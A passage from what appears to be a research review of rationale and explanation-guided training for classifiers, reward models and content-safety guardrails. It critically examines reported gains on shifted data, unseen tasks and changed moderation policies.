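On textual inference, marked words did not reliably help. Joint training lowered ELECTRA's F1 on one shifted set from 86.5% to 81.9%, and the pipeline lowered its F1 by more than 10 points even on in-distribution data. Katakkar and colleagues suggest this is because few words indicate a label on their own in this task. "Amazing" usually indicates a positive review, but whether a word indicates a contradiction depends on the other sentence. Annotators had marked about 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, compared with 80% in the inference data.

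That may explain the difference between the tasks, but a transferable vocabulary doesn't explain the gains on Amazon, where BERT's gain was largest. Only 46% of the marked vocabulary also appeared in the Amazon reviews, and those words kept their usual label 48% of the time, no better than chance.

### Which penalties help and how many marks they need

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared 18 versions of the explanation penalty, combining three attribution methods with six ways of measuring the difference between scores and marks. They fine-tuned BigBird, another older model, on film review snippets with marked words and averaged each result over three seeds. None of the versions significantly improved in-distribution accuracy, but many did better on shifted data.

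| Attribution method and penalty | In-distribution | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (label-only) | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Input-times-gradient, absolute error | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Input-times-gradient, ranking | 94.4% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| Learned extractor, cross-entropy | 94.1% | 86.4% | 83.6% | 74.7% |

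Absolute error, the penalty in the formula above, worked best overall for sentiment. Joshi, Chan and colleagues suggest that the ranking penalty is too lenient because it requires only that marked words score higher than unmarked ones.

Small differences between penalties mean little with three seeds. The Huber penalty tested is exactly half the squared error when all scores lie between 0 and 1, so the two differ only in weight. Yet with the learned extractor, accuracy on long film reviews was 82.5% with squared error and 88.7% with Huber.

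For textual inference, no penalty was consistently the best across attribution methods. The largest gain came from the ranking penalty with input-times-gradient, which raised F1 on a shifted set from 46.2% to 55.3%. This contrasts with Katakkar and colleagues' results, perhaps because the methods differ, or because this label-only model was so weak that it had more room to improve. (Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%.)

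Annotators may not need to mark each example, because automatically marking every word found in two published sentiment dictionaries worked about as well on the shifted reviews. With input-times-gradient and absolute error, accuracy on long film reviews was 95.8% with dictionary marks and 95.5% with marks for each example. But on artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling negation, only one of the dictionary-trained versions made fewer errors on average than the label-only model.

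The researchers also varied how many of the roughly 6,900 training examples had marked words. They chose these examples either at random or because a label-only model gave no word in them a high importance score. The averages below cover the three shifted sets.

| Share of examples with marks | Random choice | Choice by low importance scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 5% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
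| 15% | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

About 350 well-chosen examples did as well as the full set, but oddly, marking more of the data then made results worse. One possible reason is that at least a third of the examples in every batch had to have marks. When only 5% of the data had them, training repeated those examples much more often, so the amount of repetition changed along with the number of marks.

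Marking words can also be quicker than labelling new examples. Crowd workers took about 110 seconds to mark the words in an example whose label they already knew, compared with 141 seconds to label a new one. Joshi, Chan and colleagues report that 30 minutes of marking improved performance on unseen datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling. This result is questionable because 30 minutes is enough time to mark only 16 of the 1,000 training examples.

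### Whether the classifier really uses the marked words

Marked words are meant to help a classifier make correct predictions for the right reasons. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) found that a model can satisfy the penalty meant to make it rely on the marked words without relying on them more.

They used the same type of model, sentiment data and absolute-error penalty as *ER-Test*, but with 15 seeds. The benefit was much smaller. Penalising top-layer attention raised F1 on long film reviews from 91.0% to 93.1%, whereas accuracy had risen by 6.3 points in *ER-Test*. Much of the improvement in the average came from fewer runs doing very badly on shifted data.

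The researchers then measured how well the models' word scores matched the human marks, using attribution methods not used in training. They expressed the match as the percentage probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50 means no relationship. After training with the attention penalty, the match under top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. It stayed at 27.9 under attention rollout and barely changed, from 57.5 to 57.8, under DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through all the layers. Under one other method, it rose modestly, from 59.0 to 64.5.

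A model can attend to the marked words and still base its label on other words, because its lower layers mix information between words. In the post "@sam pathetic loser", these layers can copy the presence of a username into the numbers that represent "pathetic". The top layer then attends to "pathetic", as the penalty requires, while the label still depends on the username.

Ferreira and colleagues tested what happens when a model actually relies on the marked words by minimising the label loss while requiring the penalty to stay close to its minimum. The results below include these strict versions. Shifted F1 is the average over four review datasets.

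| Training | Match under top-layer attention | Match under DecompX | In-distribution F1 | Shifted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4% | 90.1% |
| Penalty on attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 57.4 | 94.1% | 90.9% |
| Strict limit on attention | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5% | 89.8% |
| Strict limit on rollout | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1% | 88.1% |
| Strict limit on input-times-gradient | 63.9 | 64.8 | 91.6% | 82.0% |

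A model cannot easily satisfy a strict limit on rollout or input-times-gradient by changing only one layer. Only the models trained with these two limits clearly relied more on the marked words according to other attribution methods, and they were the least accurate on shifted data. By contrast, the ordinary rollout penalty slightly improved F1 on shifted data, even though the rollout scores barely moved toward the marked words (27.9 to 28.7).

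These results undermine the claim that the penalty improves robustness by making the model rely more on the marked words. The gains appeared where that reliance had barely changed and disappeared where it had clearly increased. The penalty may instead act as a general restraint on training that makes unusually bad runs less common. Training with marks on random words would directly test this explanation.

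However, the results don't show that relying on the right words is harmful. The two strict versions also lost about 3 points on in-distribution data, so the limit may have stopped the models from using the context around the marked words. A milder increase in reliance could still help. Attribution methods only estimate what a model uses, and the study tested one model on one task, which had no strong false cue. A classifier that relies on usernames has much more to gain from switching to the marked words, and free-text rationales also helped most against strong planted cues.

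A broader study from 2025 found no consistent benefit either. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, applied an attention penalty to four small models on six datasets. It could improve performance on data from a new domain, but this depended on the task and the model. They also tested whether marks help more when they contain enough information to predict the label. They measured this with

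sufficiency = p(label | whole text) − p(label | marked words only)

where a value near zero means that the marked words are enough. Good values did not predict which datasets would benefit, so developers can't use this measure to decide whether marks are worth collecting.

### Hate speech

For hate speech, marks can also identify words that the classifier should ignore. *ER-Test* marked group names such as "Muslim" and "gay" as unimportant, because classifiers often treat any mention of these groups as hateful. It trained classifiers on posts from a white-supremacist forum and tested them on posts from another platform, Gab. The ranking penalty raised accuracy on Gab from 89.4% to 92.8%. It also roughly halved a measure of the gap between false-positive rates for posts mentioning particular groups and the overall rate. The other four penalties tested lowered accuracy and widened this gap.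 The ranking penalty was one of the worst choices for film reviews, so the best penalty for one task may not suit another.

*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) adds a loss that rewards the classifier for giving the correct label a higher score when it sees only the marked words than when it sees random words from the same post. Training doesn't use attribution scores, so the model can't reduce this loss by changing the attributions alone.

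In one study, researchers trained only the final layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, on one hate-speech dataset and tested it on tweets from another. Accuracy on the shifted tweets rose by 0.47%, while in-distribution accuracy fell by 0.8%. The match between the model's word scores and the human marks improved by about 1.1%. A version with more weight on the marks gained 1.32% on shifted data but lost 3.64% in-distribution. The 0.47% gain could easily be luck, especially since the researchers picked that version from 30 by looking at test results.

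Marks from one dataset can also help a classifier learn from a few examples of another. In *Rationale-Guided Few-Shot Classification to Detect Abusive Language*, Saha, Sheth and colleagues (2023) trained a model on HateXplain, a dataset of about 19,000 posts, to predict which words were marked. They then froze this model and used its predictions to weight each word in a new classifier. They trained the new classifier on a small sample from one of five other abuse datasets, none of which had marks. Average macro-F1 over the five datasets was as follows:

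| Training posts per label | BERT, new dataset only | BERT, trained on a similar dataset first | BERT with predicted marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.0% | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 65.9% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| 200 | 70.2% | 71.5% | 72.4% |
| All | 79.7% | 78.9% | 79.0% |

Predicted marks added almost 5 points with 50 examples per label and nothing with the full datasets. Part of that gain probably comes from HateXplain, the extra data behind the predictions, which the plain BERT model never used. The version that first trained on a similar dataset also had extra data, and the predicted marks beat it by only about 1 point.

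To check whether the predicted words mattered, Saha and colleagues gave them very low weights and all other words random weights. F1 with 50 examples fell by about 6.5% on average, which removed nearly all of the advantage over plain BERT. This suggests that the choice of words matters, although down-weighting the most abusive words would probably hurt any classifier.

### Marked regions in images

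Researchers have extended this idea to images, where a mark can be an outline or box around the relevant object. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that a few rough boxes can be enough to steer a classifier away from false cues.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) addresses a weakness in penalties based on gradients. An early version of the method penalises the gradient of the output with respect to the irrelevant parts of the input. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. A model's output could be flat when a hospital tag on an X-ray looks exactly as it does in training, yet change sharply if the tag fades a little. The penalty would then be close to zero even though the model depends on the tag.

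Their version looks for the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of the training image:

penalty = λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖ over all changes ξ smaller than ε

Here m is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and ∇f is the gradient of the output. If this maximum gradient is at most δ, changing the irrelevant pixels by a total of up to ε can change the output by at most δ · ε. The penalty therefore limits how much irrelevant pixels can affect the output, so it is harder to satisfy superficially than a penalty on attention. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so the researchers use approximations.

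In tests on two artificial and three real benchmarks, covering text and images, their method made 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods that use marks, and its accuracy was 6 points higher on average. These margins do not measure improvement over training on labels alone. Marks on a fifth of the training examples were enough to reduce shortcut learning effectively.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies guidance to vision transformers, the image equivalent of the language models discussed here. It has separate loss terms for image regions that belong to a relevant concept and regions that don't. The researchers fine-tuned on some object classes and tested on both those and others. The accuracy changes below are averages over several models.

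| Test images | Classes used in fine-tuning | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (ImageNet) | +0.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Photographs chosen because models fail on them (ImageNet-A) | +7.3 | +8.0 |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet) | +6.1 | +6.5 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| Sketches | +2.4 | +0.8 |

As in the text experiments, nearly all the benefit was on shifted data. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the gains were at least as large for classes left out of fine-tuning, so the models had learned more than where to look for particular objects. They may have learned to rely less on backgrounds in general. For sketches and other renditions, where the style of the image changes as well as the setting, less of the benefit carried over to the left-out classes.

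## Transfer to new datasets and unseen tasks

A new dataset usually differs from the training data in topic, writing style, text length and label proportions all at once. If the task is also new, the labels differ too. No single false cue explains the errors, so rationales would have to do more than steer the model away from one to help. They would have to teach it something that carries over, such as how to find the part of a text that matters.

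### Holding out a whole task

Shi and colleagues compared label-only and rationale training on unseen tasks. Their collection contains 34 Chinese-language datasets, grouped into 11 kinds of task, with about 252,500 rationales. For each of four test tasks, they trained Qwen1.5 chat models on all the other tasks and tested them on the one left out. The table gives average scores over the four tasks, calculated from the results for each task.

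| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | Label-only | With rationales | Gain from rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 8.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 40.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 billion | 62.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 1.1 |

Rationales raised the score in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gain, 14.2 points, was for the smallest model on questions about Chinese linguistics. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on three of the four tasks. Each result comes from a single training run, so gains that small could be noise.

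The rationale models were trained on labels and rationales in separate examples, with the loss averaged separately for each kind. Only this method had consistently beaten label-only training on familiar tasks. At test time the models predicted the label directly, because writing a rationale first had made such models less accurate. This keeps any effect the rationales had on the weights without the risk that a bad rationale leads to a wrong label.

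It isn't clear that rationales help more on unseen tasks than on familiar ones. When the smallest model was trained and tested on the same task, rationales raised its average over these four tasks by 4.4 points, about half as much as on unseen tasks. But the label-only model also made far more mistakes on unseen tasks. Rationales removed about 14% of its mistakes on familiar tasks and 13% on unseen ones.

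The comparison has other weaknesses. The rationale models had two training targets for every text, and the researchers didn't test shuffled rationales, so extra training could account for some of the gain. They also counted reading comprehension and reading comprehension with common sense as separate tasks, so one presumably stayed in the training data when they held out the other. Rationales also contributed little to the result they emphasise, that their 7-billion-parameter model rivals one ten times its size. On reading comprehension, their model scored 81.4 with rationales and 80.8 with labels only, while the larger model scored 80.0 without fine-tuning.

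### How much the source data matters

The choice of training data can matter more than rationales. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 704 models based on T5-Large or OLMo-7B to write a label followed by an explanation. The training examples came from e-SNLI or from e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which GPT-3 wrote the explanations. The researchers tested the models on 19 datasets from other sources. Nine covered textual inference, six covered fact-checking, and four tested whether a machine-written summary was faithful to the original article.

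The number of training examples mattered much more for OLMo than for T5. OLMo improved almost steadily from 4 to 128 examples per label, and with 128 random examples per label from e-FEVER it nearly matched a model trained on the full dataset. T5 levelled off on e-FEVER after only two examples per label, perhaps because its earlier training had included several textual inference datasets.

Selecting ambiguous examples or a deliberately diverse set made little difference to the labels, and neither method consistently beat random selection. Discarding examples with poor explanations also had little effect on the labels, although it raised an automatic score of the models' own explanations.

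The source dataset had the largest effect. With 128 examples per label, OLMo's macro-F1 averaged 63.2% over the 19 datasets after training on e-FEVER and 55.7% after training on e-SNLI, although the e-SNLI model had the higher in-distribution score. The e-FEVER model scored almost as high as the e-SNLI model on e-SNLI's test data (84.6% versus 86.0%), while the e-SNLI model was 7 points behind the e-FEVER model on e-FEVER.

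Yang and colleagues trained no model on labels alone, so their study can't show whether explanations improved transfer, harmed it or made no difference. They compared their models with the best published scores and with a classifier that always gives the most common label. The e-FEVER model was more accurate than that classifier on 15 of the 19 datasets, equally accurate on two and less accurate on two. Models that wrote better explanations also tended to predict labels better, but a generally stronger model would do both.

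In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) investigated which properties of the source data affect transfer. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on nine datasets, one at a time, and tested each version on maths, code, textual inference, sentiment and toxicity. They conclude that class balance and output length influence transfer more than surface similarity between datasets does.

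Their clearest example of the effect of class balance uses product reviews from the retailer Flipkart, about 81% of which are positive. A model trained on these reviews classified film reviews with 77.2% accuracy. When the researchers rebalanced the training set to be half negative, accuracy fell to 57.8%, even though the film reviews were also half negative, because the model labeled too many of them negative. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat long reviews as negative, since negative Flipkart reviews are longer than positive ones.

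They also report that rebalancing raised accuracy on toxicity detection from 39.1% to 50.1%. However, their main results give 49.1% for what appears to be the same unbalanced model, and guessing would get 50%.

The researchers cite results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, as evidence that output length affects transfer. Fine-tuning on code, whose answers are closer in length to GSM8K solutions, raised accuracy from 9.8% to 19.2%, while fine-tuning on arithmetic with short answers raised it only to 13.4%. But code and word problems also both require several steps, and the researchers didn't vary length alone. Task similarity still mattered a great deal, since the best source was another set of maths word problems, which raised accuracy to 45.0%.

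In this study, training on toxicity detection raised accuracy on the Flipkart reviews from 63.6% to 83.9%. Most of that gain could come from answering "positive" more often rather than from transfer, since a model that always answered "positive" would get about 81%.

Krishna and colleagues' results matter for any study that tests rationales, although their own study didn't. Adding rationales makes the output longer, and discarding bad rationales can change the class balance. Either change, rather than the content of the rationales, could cause a difference in transfer.

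### Rationales from a separate model

A classifier can also use rationales written by another model, so a small model doesn't have to write its own. In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested this on multiple-choice questions about common sense and science. A frozen model with 20 billion parameters wrote a rationale for every answer option, without knowing which option was right. A T5 model with 220 million parameters then scored each option using its rationale. The researchers wanted one rationale per option because a single rationale often reveals an answer, leaving the small model nothing to decide.

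The small model could still ignore the rationales and rely on shortcuts between questions and answers. To discourage this, Wang and colleagues also trained it on damaged rationales. They either hid the rationale or replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, and gave the model a less confident target:

target = (1 − ε) · correct answer + ε · equal probability for every option

With five options and an ε of 0.5 (an invented value), the target probability of the correct answer falls from 1 to 0.6. The model therefore learns to give high probability to an answer only when it has a usable rationale.

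The table shows accuracy on datasets the small model hadn't trained on, averaged over four seeds. The last column is for a T5 model that learned to write its own rationale before the answer.

| Trained on → tested on | No rationales | Rationales added | PINTO | Own rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA → OpenBookQA | 32.1% | 31.1% | 34.9% | 24.9% |
| CommonsenseQA → QASC | 39.2% | 40.0% | 42.3% | 31.4% |
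| OpenBookQA → CommonsenseQA | 24.9% | 25.4% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| QASC → CommonsenseQA | 45.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| QASC → OpenBookQA | 34.9% | 34.5% | 35.8% | 31.6% |

Adding rationales alone helped on three pairs and hurt on two, with an average gain of 0.4 points. PINTO outperformed the model without rationales on all five, by an average of 2.4 points. PINTO and the simpler version read the same rationales, so most of the improvement came from training on damaged ones. The less confident targets might have helped by themselves, since they discourage overconfidence, but the main comparisons don't include a model trained with such targets and no rationales.

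PINTO's gain on in-distribution data averaged about 2.7 points, so its benefit wasn't specific to new datasets. Unlike the label-only model, it also had the advantage of drawing on the knowledge of a model about 90 times its size at test time.

The T5 model that generated its own rationales did worst on every pair, and in the first row it did no better than guessing among four options. Its training rationales came from the 20-billion-parameter model, which got only 38% of CommonsenseQA questions right when it reasoned before answering. Poor training rationales are a likely reason for the low scores, as is the difficulty of generating rationales with a model of this size.

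### Classifiers that judge which answer is better

A reward model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use its output as the reward when they train chat models by reinforcement learning. As the chat model changes, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to handle shifted data.

The usual label-only version gives each answer a score s. The probability that answer A is better than answer B is

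p(A better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 73%. Training raises the probability of whichever answer people preferred, without using their reasons. In rationale-first training, the model instead writes a comparison of the answers before giving a verdict.

Three studies each compared the two approaches using the same base model and training data for both. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives accuracy on benchmarks outside their training data.

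| Study | Test | Label-only | Rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues, trained on general chat | RewardBench | 78.9% | 81.9% |
| Mahan and colleagues, trained on maths, code and logic | RewardBench, reasoning part | 70.8% | 87.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | RewardBench | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | RM-Bench | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | RMB | 66.9% | 72.0% |
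| Lee, Bai and colleagues | RM-Bench | 75.7% | 81.3% |
| Lee, Bai and colleagues | PPE Correctness | 65.8% | 64.0% |

Rationale-first training scored higher in six of the seven rows, but some of these leads are weaker than they look. Mahan and colleagues had their model write 32 rationales for each pair of answers and took the majority verdict. Voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench after training on chat data, so with a single rationale the rationale-first and label-only versions would have scored about the same. The 16-point lead in the second row is too large for voting to explain. But the base model reached 76.6% there without any fine-tuning when the researchers prompted it to reason, so label-only training had apparently damaged an ability the model already had.

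Rationales did not help on in-distribution data. Both versions scored about 74% on chat. On maths, code and logic, the rationale-first model scored 90.2%, while the label-only models scored about 94%.

The source of the rationales also mattered. Mahan and colleagues trained their best model on its own rationales, favouring those that led to the right verdict over those that led to the wrong one. They trained another version on rationales from a model that had seen which answer people preferred. This version matched the best model on in-distribution data but fell below the base model on RewardBench. That drop, which an ordinary test set would not have shown, is consistent with the train-inference mismatch.

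Chen and colleagues report results that complicate that account. They also asked stronger models to justify a known preference, yet training on about 9,000 of these rationales beat training on the same examples with labels only. Their base model was four times larger, and their rationales had a fixed structure, in which the model first set out its criteria or solved the problem itself. Either difference could explain why the method worked. The choice of base model can matter, since according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), researchers tried and failed to train a reward model of this kind from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and switched to a related model that had already learned to reason.

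After further reinforcement learning on their full dataset, Chen and colleagues' model led the label-only version by 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. The label-only model had no reinforcement learning, so these larger leads don't isolate the effect of rationales. On RewardBench the lead was only half a point. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) says scores on that benchmark are close to saturation and notes its known biases, so the benchmark may not separate good reward models well.

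The clearest evidence that rationales help most against a strong false cue comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues. They used RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content without being misled by an attractive style. On the easy pairs, the label-only and rationale-first models scored about the same (86.7% and 86.2%). On the hard pairs, where style is most misleading, the rationale-first model scored 75.9% and the label-only model 61.6%. Ludan and colleagues' experiments showed the same pattern.

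On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of difficult problems with checkable answers, the rationale-first model was much better on maths (85.6% versus 76.1%) but much worse on following instructions (52.3% versus 64.1%), and it did no better than guessing on code. The base model, prompted to judge answers without fine-tuning, beat both overall with 67.2%. Training the model to write rationales lowered its accuracy on all five parts of the benchmark, possibly because the rationales themselves got worse.

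This comparison is also imperfectly matched. The label-only model scored each answer separately, while the rationale-first model was given all the candidates together, which could help it distinguish between similar answers. Each version was trained only once.

Lee, Bai and colleagues got the best results by combining the two approaches. Their hybrid writes a rationale, and a scoring head then reads both the answers and the rationale. The training objective is the average of

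log p(correct ranking | answers, rationale)

over rationales the model writes itself. The model has no reference rationale to imitate, and a rationale earns credit only if it helps the head rank the answers correctly. The hybrid scored 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE Correctness, and it also ranked in-distribution answers better than the label-only model. A simpler hybrid, whose rationales earned credit for the accuracy of their own written scores, reached 81.7% and 71.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the scoring head a rationale to read, not from the new objective.

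The researchers also used the reward models to train chat models, which is a more realistic test of shift. Another AI model compared their answers, with a correction for length. The chat model trained with the hybrid reward model won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with the label-only reward model and 56.9% against the original chat model, but only 51.5% against the one trained with the rationale-first reward model. The first two results suggest that training with the label-only reward model did not improve the chat model and may have made it slightly worse.

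Broader surveys of reward models show a similar split between benchmarks, although they compare models with different sizes and training data. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that the best label-only model scored 95.1% on RewardBench but 70.9% on RM-Bench, where a reasoning model less than half its size scored 83.9%. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on varied preferences, including preferences about style, and rephrased the prompts to check for consistency. Label-only models had the best balance of accuracy and consistency. The accuracy of models that write their judgements fell sharply on creative and other writing tasks. Written reasons may be less useful when the better answer depends on taste, because the model has less to check.

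## Content-safety classifiers and changed moderation rules

Companies that run chatbots often add a content-safety classifier, or guardrail, that labels the user's prompt, the chatbot's answer or both as harmful or harmless. The system then blocks anything labeled harmful. The texts shift because people keep finding new ways to phrase dangerous requests, such as presenting them as role-play. The rules also shift, since a game studio might allow insults that a school forbids, and a bank might ban every topic except banking. The post about the apes would break the bank's rules even though it insults no one.

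A classifier whose only input is the post can't adapt when the moderation rules change, so developers often include the policy in the input. The model then learns p(y | x, c), where y is the label, x is the post and c is the text of the policy, and can in principle apply a policy that wasn't in its training data. But if every training example comes with the same policy, the model can predict all the labels without using it. Training on rationales (written reasoning, often long, that comes before the label) might make this less likely, because the reasoning has to connect the post to a particular rule. But it might fail, since a model can still memorise a fixed list of banned categories.

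### New policies with and without reasoning

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts and answers. They trained one version on only the labels and another to write about 300 tokens of reasoning before giving the label. They generated the reasoning examples with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that was shown the correct labels, and filtered out examples that mentioned those labels.

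They tested the models on nine standard sets of prompts and answers and on two collections with new policies, DynaGuard and CoSA. DynaGuard covers general safety, bans on financial and tax advice, and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. CoSA has five settings in which the usual rules may not apply, such as a game that permits slurs or a film that needs graphic descriptions. The table gives F1 scores for harmful content, in percent.

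| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Standard tests | DynaGuard | CoSA | Average, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77.4 | 74.6 | 82.2 | 78.8 |
| Label-only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| One-sentence reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| Dual-mode, answering directly | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning first | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 86.8 |

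The model with full reasoning scored higher than the label-only model, by 0.9 F1 points on the standard tests and 3.3 points on new policies. Nearly all of the gain on new policies comes from CoSA, where F1 rose by 6.4 points, compared with 0.5 on DynaGuard. The DynaGuard gain is doubtful because the label-only model did better in three of the four categories and had a higher simple average across them (88.5% against 87.6%).

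Sreedhar and colleagues attribute the small gain on DynaGuard to overlap between its policies and the training policy, but overlap can't fully explain it, because WildGuardMix's list of harms doesn't include financial or tax advice. Reasoning raised F1 by 1.9 points on financial advice and lowered it by 0.4 on tax advice. A ban on a topic may be easy to apply even when it is new. CoSA is harder because its policies can contradict what the model learned in training. The largest gain there was in the game setting, from 72.0% to 86.5%. Label-only training left the CoSA average slightly below the original model's, which would make sense if the model had learned to apply its training policy everywhere.

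The CoSA result is uncertain. The score with reasoning had a standard deviation of 2 points across repeated generations from the same model, and the researchers don't report results from several training runs. When they repeated the experiment with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the gain on new policies almost disappeared (83.4% with reasoning versus 83.1% without). Reasoning raised the score by 1.9 points on CoSA but lowered it by 1.4 on DynaGuard, where F1 on tax advice fell from 87.4% to 74.5%.

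The gain on the standard tests was uneven too. Seven of the nine tests came from sources other than WildGuardMix. Among those seven, reasoning raised F1 by 6.9 points on OpenAI's moderation test and by 5.9 on XSTest, which checks whether classifiers overreact to alarming words. It lowered F1 on the other five by an average of 1.2 points.

### Short reasoning, two modes and 500 examples

Cutting the reasoning to one sentence of about 15 tokens made no difference on the standard tests but removed most of the gain on CoSA. A new policy that contradicts the old one may need more explanation than a familiar rule, although on Gemma the one-sentence version did slightly better on new policies than full reasoning (84.0% versus 83.4%). Each verdict took 35% longer with one sentence of reasoning than with a label alone, and 171% longer with full reasoning.

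In dual-mode training, half of the examples contained reasoning and half only the label, and a marker at the start indicated which kind of output to produce. When it answered directly, this model beat the one trained only on labels on both the standard tests and the new policies. It had seen only half as many label-only examples, so training on reasoning must have improved its direct answers by changing the weights, much as a rationale after the label can. On CoSA, this effect added 1.4 points, and writing the reasoning at test time added another 3.3. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest answering directly while the policy stays the same and switching to reasoning when it changes.

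The researchers also say reasoning models need far less training data than other models. With 500 examples, average F1 on the standard tests was 74.6% over four random samples. It rose to 78.0% with 1,000 examples, 82.8% with 2,500 and 84.0% with 5,000, about the same as with the full dataset. But they trained no label-only model on the smaller samples, so these results can't show that labels alone would have needed more data.

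Much of the shortfall at 500 examples came from too little training rather than too few examples. These models were trained for five passes through the data. When the researchers made 50 passes through one sample of 500, F1 reached 82.8%. That run processed 25,000 examples, counting repeats, the same as five passes through 5,000, so the extra variety in the larger sample added only about 1 point. The model trained on 500 examples also scored 86.4% on new policies, higher than the label-only model trained on all the data.

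Training on varied rules may matter as much as training on reasoning. The researchers added 1,080 dialogues in which each chatbot had its own list of allowed and forbidden topics. The classifier had to decide whether a user's message was on topic, which it couldn't do if it ignored the instructions. With the extra dialogues, a reasoning model's CoSA score rose from 86.2% to 90.9%, though its DynaGuard score barely changed. No label-only model was trained on the same dialogues, so it isn't clear how much reasoning helps on CoSA beyond what more varied training rules would achieve without it.

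### One base model under familiar rules

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* made a stricter comparison and found no benefit from reasoning. Dongbin Na used the training data of GuardReasoner, a 2025 classifier that reasons before giving its verdict. GuardReasoner first learned from about 127,000 examples with written reasoning, then trained on hard examples to prefer reasoning that ended in the correct verdict.

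Na fine-tuned a Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters on this data twice, once with the reasoning and once without it. The two runs were otherwise identical, and each made one pass through the data. The models judged whether prompts were harmful, whether answers were harmful and whether answers were refusals. Average F1 over three seeds was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. The standard deviation was at most 0.4 points, so the two scores are indistinguishable. For a T5 model with 220 million parameters, training with reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02% to 72.97%, another sign that very small models are poor at writing rationales.

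LeanGuard, a label-only encoder with 395 million parameters, scored 82.90%. It reads the whole input at once and produces a label through a classification head, without generating text. It needed about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning classifier and scored higher than the released versions of GuardReasoner with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (82.05% and 82.50%). This shows that a small label-only classifier can be good enough for these tests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because LeanGuard also has a different design and newer pretraining.

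One training pass may be too little for a model to learn to reason well. But GuardReasoner was trained more fully and reached only 82.05% with a base model of the same size, which makes that explanation less likely. Longer training can also help label-only models, and it raised the encoder's score to 83.37%.

The encoder still scored 80.56% after Na corrupted 30% of its training labels. The test included no reasoning model trained on equally noisy labels, so it doesn't show which approach tolerates label errors better. The study also doesn't contradict the idea that reasoning needs fewer examples. The label-only encoder already scored 81.43% with a quarter of the data.

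### Why reasoning could help without adding information

Na also considers an argument that reasoning can't improve a verdict at all. At test time, the model generates its reasoning r from the input x. Apart from random choices of wording, r contains nothing that wasn't in x or in the model's weights. Once x is known, r therefore reveals nothing more about the correct label y:

I(y; r | x) = 0

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much seeing r reduces uncertainty about y, on average, when x is known. An ideal classifier with unlimited computation would gain nothing from r.

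A real classifier has limited computation, and this is the gap in the argument. The intermediate lines of a long multiplication also contain no information beyond the two numbers being multiplied, but writing them down makes the product much easier to find. In the same way, a model could first work out which exception in a policy applies. (The argument doesn't cover training, where rationales add supervision.)

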